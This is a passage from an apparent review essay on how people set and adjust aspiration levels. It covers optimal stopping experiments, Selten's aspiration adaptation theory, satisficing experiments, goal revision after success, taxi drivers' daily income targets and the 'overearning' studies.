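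A threshold could still produce this gradual climb if it varied from moment to moment or from student to student. But in either case the curve should approach 100 percent for the snacks people like most, and it reached only 50 percent. Students may have kept looking partly because a glance took only about a third of a second, so even after finding a favorite, they could check another snack with almost no loss of time until time ran short.

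When time ran short, a snack's position had a large effect on whether students chose it. In sets of 16, they saw only 5.5 snacks on average. In sets of nine, they were almost 60 percent more likely to choose the snack in the center than one elsewhere, though the computer had placed the snacks at random.

### When a refused offer is gone

In all these experiments, people could go back to something they had seen earlier. House sellers and job seekers often can't, and they may also face a deadline. Baumann, Singmann and colleagues studied this situation in *A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior* (2020), using a simulated search for a plane ticket. Participants saw up to ten prices, one at a time, and couldn't go back to a price they had refused. Anyone who refused nine had to take the tenth. Participants first practiced with the price distribution, which had a mean of $180 and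 a standard deviation of $20. They then bought 200 tickets and earned more for cheaper ones.

The shopper can find the best policy by working backward from the deadline, as in Simon's house-selling problem. She should accept the ninth price if it is below $180, which is what the tenth would be on average. Her limit is about $172 for the eighth price, $162 for the fifth and $156 for the first, so it rises slowly at first and steeply at the end.

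The highest price participants would accept rose in a straight line as the search went on. A model with only a starting limit and a constant step described their choices almost as well as one with a separate limit for every position, and better than one that added a bias to the optimal curve. Everybody accepted higher prices later in the search, so their standards fell at every step and not just after a whole search had failed.

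People's price limits followed a straight line rather than the optimal curve, so they accepted too readily at first and were too choosy from about the seventh price on. At the ninth price they took only 28 percent of tickets, which corresponds to a limit of roughly $168, when they should have taken half. On average they stopped slightly too soon, at position 4.7 compared with 5.2 under the optimal policy. This cost them only 6 percent of their possible earnings.

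In a second experiment, Baumann and colleagues changed the distribution of prices. People searched too long when bargains were rare and stopped too soon when bargains were common, as a straight-line rule predicts. The rule also held when people had no practice and saw realistic product prices taken from Amazon, though the screen showed each product's average price.

### What practice teaches

Baumann and colleagues found no improvement over 200 tickets. Several earlier studies of the secretary problem had also found that people didn't learn, but Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning When to Stop Searching*, found fast learning in an online version. The player opened 7 or 15 boxes of money one by one and won only by stopping at the box with the most. Players knew nothing in advance about the amounts, which could reach $100 million, but the distribution stayed the same from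 game to game. The 6,537 players were unpaid and played 48,336 games in total.

Someone who knew the distribution and played perfectly would win 62 percent of the 7-box games and 60 percent of the 15-box games. Players did poorly in their first game, but their win rate rose by about 25 percentage points over the first ten games and came within 5 to 10 points of that maximum. Those who played at least seven games showed the same pattern, so the rise wasn't only because weak players quit.

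Players also changed how they decided when to stop. In the first game, a fixed chance of stopping at each new highest box, whatever amount was in it, best described their behavior. After a game or two, a separate threshold for each position fitted best. With seven boxes, these thresholds were statistically indistinguishable from the optimal ones after four games. Players also opened slightly fewer boxes with experience because they passed up the best box less often, though stopping too soon remained the more common mistake.

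The results probably conflict because practice mainly teaches people what offers to expect. Goldstein and colleagues note that earlier researchers had often described the distribution to participants, let them sample from it beforehand, or showed them only ranks. Baumann's ticket buyers also knew the prices before they started, so they had little left to learn except the shape of the optimal curve, which they didn't learn in 200 rounds. Sample size matters too, and one of the earlier studies had 12 to 14 people per condition. That study also compared blocks of 40 games, whereas most of the learning online took place in the first ten games.

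These thresholds are all estimated from behavior, and people may not have any such number in mind. Bugbee and Gonzalez (2025), in *Setting and Adjusting Thresholds in an Optimal Stopping Task*, had 143 people play 50 rounds of a similar game with ten boxes. One group simply played. Before each box opened, a second group had to state the lowest value they would accept, and a third had to state it and obey it. The first group found the best box 46 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the second and 38 percent for the third. Accuracy rose with practice, but the stated thresholds got no closer to the optimum.

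Bugbee and Gonzalez conclude that people don't set thresholds and instead stop when they expect, from cases they remember, that stopping will turn out well. They also report that the second group followed their own thresholds on only 21 percent of boxes. That figure is hard to reconcile with the others. The boxes averaged 50 and the group's thresholds averaged 59, so most boxes should have fallen short, yet according to the reported breakdown, participants planned to take more than half of them. The comparison between groups is better evidence. It shows that people are bad at stating a good threshold, though they might still behave as if they had one.

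Goldstein and colleagues also checked how a win affects the next game. Players who stopped too soon by the optimal rule but won anyway stopped more readily in their second game than players who had made the same mistake and lost. Likewise, players who held out too long and won held out longer the next time than those who had held out too long and lost. So a lucky win tended to preserve a player's threshold, whether it was too low or too high, while a loss tended to correct it. By the fifth game the difference had disappeared. But a player who has won has nothing more to gain in that game, so these results show how people adjust a threshold to reach a fixed goal, not whether success makes them want more.

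## How do people adjust several goals that cannot be traded against each other?

A manager may want profit, market share and a good reputation all at once, without being able to say how much profit a point of market share is worth. Simon's 1955 model gave each goal its own aspiration level, but didn't specify which level changes first, or by how much, when the manager can't reach them all. The German economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten specified this in 1962 in their aspiration adaptation theory. They wrote in German, and Selten restated the theory more formally in English in *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (1996).

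Selten doubted that people could have consistent preferences over everything they care about. In a lecture, *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (Selten, 2011), he argued that checking a set of preferences for consistency is an NP-complete problem, so no known method stays fast as the number of preferences grows. This matters for someone with hundreds of preferences to reconcile. The more ordinary difficulty for a manager with two goals is not knowing how a larger market share now will affect profit in five years.

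### Up one step, down one step

In the theory, each goal has its own scale, marked off in steps. An aspiration level is then a list with one figure per goal, such as a profit of $40 million and a market share of 20 percent, and the possible lists form a grid. The manager doesn't know in advance which points on the grid are feasible, but she can find out about any one of them, for instance by asking her departments whether they could deliver it. She ranks her goals by urgency, which settles what she tries to raise first. She also has a retreat variable, the goal she lowers if she has asked for too much. She then proceeds as follows:

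1. If the current level isn't feasible, lower the retreat variable by one step and check again, until the level is feasible.
2. Try to raise the most urgent goal by one step. If that isn't feasible, try the next most urgent goal, and so on.
3. Repeat step 2 after every successful rise. When no single step up is feasible, stop and carry out the plan.

Suppose a manager can raise profit in steps of $10 million and market share in steps of 5 percentage points, but profit in millions of dollars plus twice the share in percent can be at most 100. She starts at (40, 20), a profit of $40 million and a share of 20%, where the sum is 80. If profit is more urgent, she moves to (50, 20) and then to (60, 20). She stops there because neither (70, 20) nor (60, 25) is feasible. If share is more urgent, she moves to (40, 25) and then stops at (40, 30). Selten also lets the urgency order change from one point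 on the grid to the next, so a manager who raises profit once and then share ends at (50, 25).

All of these stopping points lie on the edge of what is feasible, and she never asks which is best. If a point of share were worth $3 million to her, (40, 30) would be worth $130 million and (60, 20) only $120 million, but she could get $150 million from a 50 percent share and no profit. If a point were worth $1 million, (60, 20) would beat (40, 30), and the best choice would be a profit of $100 million and no market share. Her urgency order only determines what she tries next and doesn't set a rate of exchange between profit and share.

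If she starts each period from where she stopped in the last one, her aims don't change until the limit changes. If a boom raises the limit from 100 to 120, a profit-first manager raises her aims from (60, 20) to (80, 20). If the limit then falls back to 100 and share is her retreat variable, she lowers her aims to (80, 10). Her circumstances are the same as before the boom, but she now aims for $20 million more profit and half as much market share.

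This manager is more ambitious than Simon's chooser, who takes the first satisfactory option. She does not settle for a level while a higher one is feasible. If profit were her only goal, she would reach 100, the same level a maximizer would choose. Although she would take more of any of her goals, she differs from a maximizer because she has several and no way to add them up.

### Fifty periods as a monopolist

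To test the theory, researchers need people to state their goals and aspiration levels. Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch (2012), in *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited*, had 63 participants run a simulated monopoly for 50 periods. Participants knew which variables affected which, in what direction, and where there were delays, but not how large the effects were. Their pay rose with total profit.

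In each period, participants chose which short-term variables to control, such as profit, product quality, brand awareness or unit cost, and set a level for each. The computer then showed them whether the levels were feasible together and whether any could be higher. They could change goals and levels as often as they liked before running the period, even in ways that broke the theory's rules. They usually pursued several goals at once. According to Selten, 92 percent of the goal systems in use at the end of a period had more than one variable.

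Selten and colleagues found that participants adjusted their aspiration levels in strong agreement with the theory's basic principles. Selten's *Experimente über dynamische Investitionsentscheidungen in einer stochastischen Umgebung* gives figures for a second experiment, on investment, that used the same approach. When an aspiration level was feasible and could go higher, participants raised exactly one goal 80 percent of the time. When it wasn't feasible, they lowered exactly one goal 77 percent of the time. When it was feasible but couldn't go higher, they went on to the next period 86 percent of the time.

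A rule that allows almost any move could score just as well, so Selten subtracts from each rule's score the proportion of possible moves it allows. For example, if three goals can each rise, fall or stay the same, only 3 of the 27 combinations raise one goal and leave the others unchanged. The subtraction lowers the scores by 6 to 13 percentage points, to between 64 and 80 percent.

The software probably helped produce these scores. It reported whether there was room for improvement, and in the investment experiment it let participants pick one goal and ask for its best feasible value, which makes it natural to move one goal at a time. The scores also don't test the urgency order, because raising any single goal counted as a success for the theory.

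Participants in the monopoly experiment tended to earn more when their goals covered current profit, product quality and brand awareness. Someone who neglected quality could earn more in one period but lost customers later. The highest earner tracked all three in every period and made more than 94 percent of the maximum profit the researchers calculated from the equations. So a person could come close to the maximum by following separate goals without knowing the equations, though this was the best of 63 results.

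*Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation* (Selten, 2008) reports that participants with at least median success changed their goal variables less often than the rest, and that persistence had a strong positive correlation with success. Persistence may have helped them, but people who are doing well also have less reason to change goals.

Selten reports that participants' aspiration levels hardly changed for several periods "in many cases", but does not give a number. Participants who reached such a nearly stationary level tended to be more successful and more persistent. Some of them then broke the theory's rules to look for a more profitable level at which to settle. In the example above, this would be like temporarily giving up a feasible profit of 60 to see where a larger market share leads. These participants had stopped raising their levels without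 deciding that they had enough, which is unsurprising because every extra unit of profit added to their pay.

### Aims during a calm spell

The investment experiment gives better evidence about how success affects aims. In the experiment, 68 economics students from Berlin and Kiel ran a financial institution for up to 60 periods by setting goals, and another 68 entered the amounts to borrow and invest directly. They could choose between safer projects that paid 11 percent and riskier ones that paid 25 percent, before defaults. On average, 6 percent of the safer investments and 14 percent of the riskier ones defaulted in a normal period, compared with about 20 and 61 percent in a crisis. Students knew that at least one crisis was very likely, but not how severe it would be. If losses exceeded the institution's equity, the game ended and the student kept only a quarter of the profit.

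Before the first crisis, students who entered amounts directly tended to take on more and more risk, while those who set goals kept their risk roughly level. One goal they could set was the highest default rate the institution could survive, and Selten suggests that having to choose this figure made them realize they had learned nothing about crises. Students did learn about normal default rates during calm periods, which may explain some of the increase in risk in the other group, but the rest seems to be a response to success itself.

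Selten's figures only partly support his conclusion that setting goals leads to better results. Among students who stayed solvent, those with goals scored 348 on average, compared with 258 for the others. But 51 percent of the students with goals went bankrupt, compared with 44 percent of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Across all students, the average was 189 for those with goals and 168 for those without. A later experiment, reported in *Designing for Deliberative Goal-Based Decision Making in Environments with Rare Adverse Events* (2016), supports the conclusion more firmly. Participants had to set targets for three goals that the researchers had chosen. This improved performance and reduced, but didn't eliminate, the drift toward risk.

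### Asking sellers what would satisfy them

Werner Güth, an economist then at the Max Planck Institute in Jena, and his coauthors asked participants for their aspiration levels and made their pay depend on the answers. For *Satisficing in sales competition* (2009), Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues put 128 students into two-seller markets for 24 periods. Demand could be weak, medium or strong. For each case, a seller had to state how much she would sell, how much she expected her rival to sell, and what profit would satisfy her. She had to meet her aspiration in all three cases, so a large profit in a strong market couldn't make up for a poor one in a weak market.

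In the medium market, the price was 24 minus the total quantity that the two sellers supplied. A seller who offers 6 units and expects her rival to offer 8 therefore expects a price of 10 and a profit of 60. If she aspires to a profit of 64, this plan falls short. She can lower her aspiration to 60, offer 8 units for an expected profit of 64, or decide that her rival will offer only 7, which raises her expected profit to 66.

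For the first 12 periods, sellers had to revise a failing plan until it passed. About 77 percent of plans passed at the first attempt. When a plan failed, 66 percent of the changes were to the seller's aspirations, about 17 percent were to her own sales, and about 17 percent were to her forecast of her rival's sales.

In the last 12 periods, sellers could go ahead with a failing plan, but in any given period more than 60 percent still had a plan that passed. About 48 percent satisficed throughout at least the last nine periods, and 11 percent never satisficed. But when sellers learned that a plan had failed, they revised it only 11 percent of the time, so nearly all the satisficing came from plans that passed on the first attempt. The test is also weaker than Simon's stopping rule, because a seller who aspires to almost nothing will nearly always pass it.

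Sellers tended to change their aspirations and leave their sales nearly unchanged. The published version, *Satisficing search versus aspiration adaptation in sales competition* (2011), describes this as consistent with aspiration adaptation theory. In the earlier version, Berninghaus and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, which they admitted was hindsight. They suggested that a seller can lower an aspiration without any calculation but has to think through the market again to find a better quantity.

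Among sellers who satisficed, 94 percent also set at least one aspiration below the profit they expected, and 70 percent did so for all three levels of demand. The payment rule gave them a reason to be cautious. When pay depended on aspirations, a seller whose profit reached her aspiration was paid exactly the amount she had aspired to. If her profit fell short, she was paid only a lower aspiration that it did reach, if there was one. Berninghaus and colleagues doubt that caution fully explains the low aspirations, because 77 percent of sellers still set at least one too low in a related experiment that let them allow for several forecasts.

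Average aspirations rose during the first 12 periods and were higher still in the last 12, when they changed little from period to period. Sellers earned more by entering a higher aspiration, as long as their profit reached it, so they may simply have learned which figures to enter.

When a plan met their aspirations in the first 12 periods, sellers in Jena kept it unchanged 96 percent of the time, although most could have aimed for more. In Selten's investment experiment, students usually raised their aspiration level if it was feasible and could go higher. One likely reason for the difference is that Selten's software showed people when they could do better, while the Jena software showed them only whether they had met their aspirations. The tasks also differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that people keep a modest aim longer when they aren't told that more is possible.

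### Boom and slump

An investor also faces goals that are hard to compare if she wants a satisfactory return both when a risky asset pays off and when it fails. In *Satisficing in Financial Decision Making*, Fellner-Röhling, Güth and Maciejovsky (2005) distinguished three returns: the lowest she wants to guarantee, the return from investing everything without risk, and a higher return she would count as a real success.

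Experiments gave this approach mixed support. Güth (2006), in *Satisficing in Portfolio Selection*, acknowledged that the data poorly supported parts of the approach and concluded that people need teaching or practice to satisfice. Güth, Levati and Ploner (2006), in *Is Satisficing Absorbable?*, let participants practice satisficing and then choose freely, and found some evidence that they kept using it. Berninghaus and colleagues note that people took up satisficing in such portfolio tasks when there were two possible states of the world, but were less likely to when there were three.

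In an experiment by Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues (2016), reported in *(Sub) Optimality and (Non) Optimal Satisficing in Risky Decision Experiments*, participants could recognize some mistakes without weighing their chances in a boom against their chances in a slump. The 298 students in Rome divided an endowment between a bond and a risky asset, and the return determined their chance of winning €14 instead of €4. Suppose a student has 2 units and the bond pays 0.4 per unit. If she puts about 0.14 into the asset, she is certain to win €14 in a boom and has a 75 percent chance in a slump. If she puts in 0.5, she is still certain to win it in a boom, but her chance in a slump falls to 60 percent. She can therefore tell that 0.5 is too much without knowing how likely a boom is.

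Students could see these chances by moving a slider before they chose. Yet a follow-up study, *Behavioral patterns and reduction of sub-optimality*, describes optimal satisficing as rare and the differences between people as striking. Satisficing is optimal when the investor can't raise her aspiration for one case without lowering it for the other. In *Prior-Free Optimality and Satisficing*, Güth (2008) reviewed experiments that paid people for their aspirations and also rejected this weak form of optimality. These investors set their aspirations below the limit that Sauermann and Selten's manager would have reached. They may have been content with what they had or not noticed that they could get more.

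### Whose goals, and what kind of conflict?

Most of this evidence comes from the groups around Selten in Bonn and Güth in Jena, and most of the participants whose background is known were students. In Israel, Rosenfeld and Kraus asked 41 computer science students to write programs that shopped for a television (*Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*). Prices averaged 1,000, visiting each further store cost 15, and the best rule was to buy at any price below 789. About 30 of the programs bought immediately if they found a price below a set level. Otherwise, they visited a set number of stores and bought the cheapest television they had found.

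Rosenfeld and Kraus compare settling for a higher price to a retreat in aspiration adaptation theory. But a television buyer who only wants to keep her total cost down has one goal, so her search is closer to Simon's original procedure. In a second task, 57 students wrote programs that set the price and quality of a monopolist's product. Judges found elements of the theory in about 44 of the programs, but about half of those searched for only one of the two values and set the other by a fixed formula. *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2011) extended the work to negotiations with five and six parameters.

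Selten called the theory "a useful point of departure" and expected it to need changes to fit observed behavior. The tasks also gave participants a reason to raise their aims, because they earned more by making more profit or meeting higher aspirations. Someone who cared about profit only up to a certain level would have given up money by stopping there.

The goals in the monopoly experiment were hard to compare only because participants didn't know the equations. The researchers, who did, could calculate how much current profit was worth giving up for brand awareness. The Milwaukee managers who argued over playgrounds in the 1930s disagreed about what a playground was for, so even a complete set of equations wouldn't have settled how to split the money.

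## What do people do after reaching a personal target?

A person who reaches a target can stop for the day, aim higher tomorrow, or do both. Psychologists have mostly asked people what they will aim for next, while economists have mostly recorded when people stop. People usually raise their goals after a success. Workers who choose their own hours are slightly more likely to stop after an unusually good spell, but few behave as if they had a fixed daily target.

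### The next goal

Simon borrowed the term "level of aspiration". Artinger and colleagues trace it to Tamara Dembo, who wrote of an *Anspruchsniveau* in 1931, and to Kurt Lewin, who used the English phrase in 1935. In the early experiments, some of them by Ferdinand Hoppe, people did a task several times and said before each attempt what result they would try for. They usually raised their goal after reaching it and lowered it less readily after missing it. Lewin thought that a successful person typically sets the next goal a little above her last achievement, and so keeps raising her level of aspiration.

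Later studies mostly agree. Theobald, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How (much) do people revise their goals after success and failure?*, pooled 29 results from 21 studies. The further people performed above or below their goal, the more they tended to raise or lower the next one. Every result was positive, and the average correlation was 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average was 0.54 for success alone and 0.43 for failure alone, though these come from only five and seven results.

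These correlations measure how closely goal revisions follow results, not how large the revisions are, so they don't show that goals climb over time. If one runner always raises her goal by a tenth of the amount she beat it by, and another always raises hers by the full amount, both have a correlation of 1.

Part of the correlation may also be an artifact of the arithmetic. Suppose a student's goals and test scores both vary at random around 70, with the same spread, and neither affects the other. When she happens to set a goal of 80, she will probably miss it, and her next goal will probably be lower. Over many tests, the gap between her score and her goal will correlate at 0.5 with the change in her goal, even though she never responds to her results.

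Experiments in which the researcher controls the feedback avoid this problem. Theobald and colleagues describe one from 2008 in which Tolli and Schmidt manipulated the feedback people got on how well they had solved anagrams. Positive feedback made people more confident, and more confident people set higher goals. Negative feedback had the opposite effect. So the direction of the adjustment seems secure, though its size is still uncertain.

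The role of confidence also suggests that people raise their goals partly because they learn from success what they can do, just as the freelance designer may have learned from the generous client what her work was worth. Evidence is mixed on whether people respond differently to a success they attribute to luck. Theobald and colleagues found that people's beliefs about whether they had controlled the result didn't consistently predict how they revised their goals.

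### When success lowers the goal

Two psychological theories make opposite predictions about what people do after they succeed. Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory predicts that people who meet a goal gain confidence and set a harder one. In Charles Carver and Michael Scheier's control theory, people compare their rate of progress with the rate they need, and ease off if they are ahead.

Theobald and colleagues suggest that control theory may fit better when each result counts toward a total. Say a student has to summarize 70 pages in ten days, so she plans on seven a day. If she summarizes 16 on the first day, she has 54 left and needs only six a day. If she does none on the first day, she needs almost eight. Her daily goal falls after success and rises after failure because the total stays the same.

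The best evidence on this question comes from people who missed their targets. In a 1982 study by Campion and Lord, many students who missed the grade they wanted on one midterm aimed higher on the next to make up for it. They usually lowered their goal for the whole course only after failing repeatedly. Few other studies have used goals that add up to a total, as midterm grades do, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence on limited aims. Most of the evidence that goals rise after success comes from tasks with no natural point at which a person has done enough.

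The kind of goal matters in other ways too. Theobald and colleagues report that in Ilies and Judge (2005), people raised their goals significantly after success if the goal concerned their own score, but not if it concerned how they did relative to others. Wang and Mukhopadhyay (2012) found that people raised their goals a lot after success in activities they value for their own sake, such as exercise, but very little after success in solving anagrams. Only one or two studies support each of these findings, so they are more useful for showing exceptions to a general law than for establishing new laws.

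Deadlines affect how people respond to failure. *Missing the mark* (Donovan and Williams, 2003) followed 100 college track and field athletes through a season. Athletes who missed their goals were more likely to lower them in the second half of the season than in the first. Baumann's ticket buyers likewise accepted higher prices as they had fewer chances left to buy.

### Do taxi drivers have a daily target?

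New York taxi drivers can show that they have had enough by stopping work, which people in studies of exams or a sports season can't do because the calendar fixes their number of attempts. A driver who doesn't own his cab typically leases one for a 12-hour shift at a fixed fee, pays for fuel, keeps all the fares and tips, and goes home when he likes.

A driver who stops each day once he has made $240 works 12 hours when he earns $20 an hour and only eight when he earns $30. His hours have an elasticity of −1 with respect to hourly earnings, which means that a 1 percent rise in hourly earnings reduces his hours by about 1 percent. Over the two days he works 20 hours to make $480, but he could have made the same amount in 18 by working six hours on the $20 day and 12 on the $30 day. An optimizing driver works longer when pay is temporarily higher, so his elasticity is positive.

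In 1997 the economists Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler reported that New York City taxi drivers worked fewer hours, not more, on days when they earned more per hour. They used three sets of handwritten trip sheets, covering 70 shifts by 13 drivers, 1,044 shifts by 484 drivers, and 712 shifts by 712 drivers. Their simplest estimates of the elasticity of hours with respect to the hourly wage ran from −0.62 to −0.19, meaning that a 1% higher wage went with roughly 0.2% to 0.6% fewer hours.

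Errors in the recorded hours could produce a negative estimate even if drivers had no targets. If a sheet shows an eight-hour shift as ten hours, the driver seems to have worked longer and earned less per hour. Camerer and his coauthors therefore used other drivers' earnings on the same day to measure how good the day was. The estimates were then between −1.31 and −0.93 in the two larger samples, close to what a fixed target implies, and near zero in the sample of 13 drivers.

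Henry Farber, an economist at Princeton, disputed this in a series of papers. He argued that using other drivers' earnings doesn't remove influences that affect all drivers on the same day. For example, if bad weather makes drivers want to go home early, the few who stay out find passengers more easily, so high earnings go with short hours even if nobody has a target. Farber also doubted that a driver has one hourly wage for the whole day, since earnings change from hour to hour.

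In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), Farber looked instead at each driver's decision after every trip to continue or stop. One day's takings are a tiny part of a driver's lifetime earnings, so a good morning should hardly change how much he wants the next dollar, and hours worked should affect his decision far more. Farber found no statistically significant effect of income on stopping, but the sample was small and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

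Three years later, in *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, Farber allowed each driver's income target to differ from day to day. He found some sign of targets, but each driver's target varied a great deal, and most shifts ended before the driver reached it. In 2011, Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng reanalyzed the same data. They gave drivers targets for both hours and income, based on each driver's earlier shifts, and concluded that this model fitted the data.

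### Five million shifts

Electronic meters made much larger samples possible. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, Farber (2014) analyzed just over 5 million shifts by 8,802 drivers between 2009 and 2013. The simple method gave an elasticity of −0.10, after allowing for differences between drivers. The elasticity rose to +0.59 when he measured each day by the earnings of other drivers. It was higher on night shifts (0.63) than on day shifts (0.37), perhaps because night drivers can more easily extend a good shift.

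A positive average doesn't rule out targets altogether. In the model Farber tested, a dollar below the target is worth more to the driver than a dollar above it. He stops exactly at the target only if the day's pay is good enough to keep him working up to that point but not beyond it. On a very good day he goes past it, and on a very bad one he gives up before he gets there. If a dollar below the target is worth one and a half times as much as a dollar above, and drivers' ordinary elasticity is 0.5, Farber's formula implies that they should stop at the target whenever hourly earnings are within roughly 6 to 8 percent of what they expected. That covers about nine days in ten. (The working paper gives 98 percent, but its own formula yields the lower figure.)

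Farber therefore looked separately at the half of days on which average earnings were within 2 percent of the expected level. If all drivers aimed for a fixed sum, the elasticity on these days should have been close to −1, but it was +0.38. This is lower than the 0.58 he found on other days, so a few drivers may have had targets some of the time. Still, a positive elasticity is strong evidence against the view that most drivers go home once they have made a set amount.

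He also estimated a separate elasticity for each of about 2,500 drivers with long records. It was negative for about 25 percent of day drivers and 11 percent of night drivers, though chance alone would make some estimates negative. Only about one day driver in a thousand had an elasticity below −0.5.

Drivers became more responsive to good days as they gained experience. Among new drivers, the elasticity rose from about 0.3 in the second week to 0.6 after six months and 0.7 by the third year. Drivers who quit within 12 shifts had lower elasticities than those who stayed, but the rise was just as clear among drivers who stayed longer, so it mostly reflects learning. Beginners already had a positive elasticity on average, so they don't seem to start out as target earners.

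### A target that moves during the shift

In *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, Thakral and Tô (2021) reexamined when drivers end their shifts, using data on more than 37,000 drivers and 5.8 million shifts in 2013. They compared drivers who had worked equally long and accounted for the time, the weather, the neighborhood and each driver's habits.

After 8.5 hours, a driver has a 13.2 percent chance of stopping at the end of a trip. If he has earned 10 percent more than usual, or about $26, the chance rises to about 13.6 percent. If he earned all of the extra $26 in the most recent hour, it rises to about 14.6 percent. An extra $26 from the first four hours has little or no effect.

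A driver with a fixed target wouldn't care when the money came in, because $26 in the morning brings him as close to the target as $26 in the afternoon. Thakral and Tô's explanation is that he judges his earnings against a reference point that catches up with them. In their model, the reference point after trip *t* is

*Rₜ* = *θRₜ₋₁* + (1 − *θ*)*Eₜ*,

where *Eₜ* is what he would now expect to earn over the whole shift, given his surprises so far, and *θ* is a number between 0 and 1. If *θ* is 1, the reference point stays where it was at the start of the day. If *θ* is 0, it moves immediately to the new expectation.

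They estimate that the reference point adjusts by about 40 percent of a surprise in earnings within an hour and 90 percent within four hours. Suppose a driver expects to make $270 and gets an extra $50 from a lucky run of passengers. An hour later his reference point is $290, so he still feels $30 ahead and is a little more inclined to go home. After four hours it is $315, and he feels only $5 ahead.

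This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. If a day is busy from the start, the reference point has mostly risen by the time drivers think about stopping, and they look like Farber's optimizers. If business picks up only late in the day, they look a little like target earners. In the model, a driver whose reference point rises immediately with every success never gets ahead of it, so he maximizes as if he had no target.

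The reference point may not be an aspiration level, because Thakral and Tô define it by what a driver expects, not by what would satisfy him. They also don't observe it directly, but infer it from his average earnings on the same weekday and his luck so far.

They considered several other explanations. To check whether busy hours were just more tiring, they used the speed of nearby cabs to isolate earnings that came from light traffic. Recent income still had a strong effect, though the estimates were noisier. A good hour also tends to predict more good business, so it isn't a sign that business is about to slow down. Lack of cash doesn't explain the pattern either, since drivers who owned their cabs responded more strongly than others.

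Thakral and Tô's findings on experience differ from Farber's. Drivers who first appeared in April 2013 or later didn't react more to recent earnings than established drivers did, and their reactions didn't change significantly as they gained experience. Both results could be right, because a driver can learn on which days a long shift pays well and still tend to go home after an hour of high earnings.

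Time worked affects when drivers stop much more than money earned does. Between five and ten and a half hours into a shift, the chance of stopping after a trip rises from about 2 percent to 28 percent. At 8.5 hours, another ten minutes of work raises that chance by more than 7 percent of its value, over twice the effect of having earned 10 percent more all day. Some drivers may aim to work a set number of hours, which is also a target but is unrelated to income. Thakral and Tô simulated drivers who follow such a rule and found that the statistical models in earlier studies could wrongly show that higher income made them more or less likely to stop.

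### Earning enough for the day

Results for other occupations are equally mixed. Thakral and Tô list studies in which California pear packers and Hawaiian swordfish fishermen worked less when pay was higher, and others in which Stockholm taxi drivers and Florida lobster fishermen worked more. *Taxi Drivers’ Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* treated failed bookings in Singapore as bad luck and found that drivers responded as income targeting predicts.

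Most of these studies infer the target from behavior. Dupas and Robinson, in *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, asked 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in western Kenya how much cash they needed each day, and found that many treated this amount as the day's target. Such a target depends on what the driver has to pay for, so it can go up or down from one day to the next without any success or failure at work. (Needs may themselves grow with income over the years, but that is a slower process.)

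Dupas and Robinson suggest that the target may help drivers keep going. Pedaling passengers around is exhausting, and a driver who decides after each trip whether to continue may quit too early. A rule of earning enough for the day's needs gives him a reason to take one more passenger. If this conjecture is right, the driver uses the target mainly to make himself work, and a limited aim can lead people to work longer as well as to stop.

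People who stop early on a good day may still want more over a longer period. Farber describes a field experiment by Ernst Fehr and Lorenz Goette (2007), who temporarily raised bicycle messengers' pay per delivery. The messengers worked more over the month but less per day. An observer might conclude that they had limited aims or that they wanted as much as they could get, depending on whether the observer saw only single days or only monthly totals.

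The goal-revision studies recorded what goal a student set for the next exam, but rarely whether she would have stopped studying once she was sure of reaching it. The taxi data show when a driver stopped, but nobody asked him what he hoped to make that day or the next. If a good Monday raised his target for Tuesday, he should have stopped later on Tuesday. Thakral and Tô found no significant relationship between the previous day's earnings and when a driver stopped. This is some evidence that rises in a driver's target don't carry over to the next day, although one day's earnings may change a target too little to detect.

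### Working for chocolate nobody will eat

In *Overearning* (2013), Christopher Hsee, Jiao Zhang, Cindy Cai and Shirley Zhang studied people who, unlike taxi drivers, had no rough idea of a normal day's earnings to go by. Each participant listened to pleasant piano music and could press a key to interrupt it with a noise like sawing wood. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 noises and low earners for every 120. Both groups knew from the start that they could eat their chocolates afterwards but couldn't take any away. Earning and eating each lasted five minutes, according to the description that Bownds (2013) quotes.

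High earners predicted that they would eat 3.75 chocolates on average, HuffPost reports. They earned 10.7 and ate 4.3, while low earners earned 2.5. These earnings correspond to about 215 noises for high earners and 300 for low earners, so a sixfold increase in pay reduced the amount of work by less than a third. Hsee and his coauthors call this "mindless accumulation", meaning that people work until they are tired rather than until they have enough.

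Someone unsure of her appetite might sensibly earn one or two extra chocolates, but hardly six. Participants may also have kept pressing the key because they thought the experiment was about pressing keys, or because they didn't want to sit idle for five minutes, and these explanations are harder to rule out. Hsee suggests that the result might apply to working life but doesn't claim to have shown that it does. Neither satisficing nor maximizing describes the participants very well. They weren't satisficing, because they kept earning chocolates long past the amount they said they would eat, and if they were trying to maximize their enjoyment, they did it badly.

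In a second experiment, people earned jokes, which they had to read within three minutes. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) puts the best number at 6.6 on average, because any more went by too fast to enjoy. Participants who weren't prompted earned 11.3. Those who were first asked how many jokes they wanted earned 6.9 and were significantly happier at the end. The question didn't make jokes harder to earn or less funny, so the unprompted participants seem to have overearned mainly because they had never set themselves a target.

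The researchers also capped some participants' earnings at 12 chocolates, showing them a message when they reached the maximum, while others could carry on. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*, those with the cap worked less, listened to more music and rated themselves happier. The cap was almost three times what high earners had eaten in the first experiment, so even a generous limit made people better off.

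## Do material wants grow with income?

The people who earned more chocolate than they could eat had only a few minutes to get used to having plenty, while someone who gets a raise has years. Over that time, her happiness may rise and then drift back to its old level, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. A different possibility is that the income she says she needs will rise.

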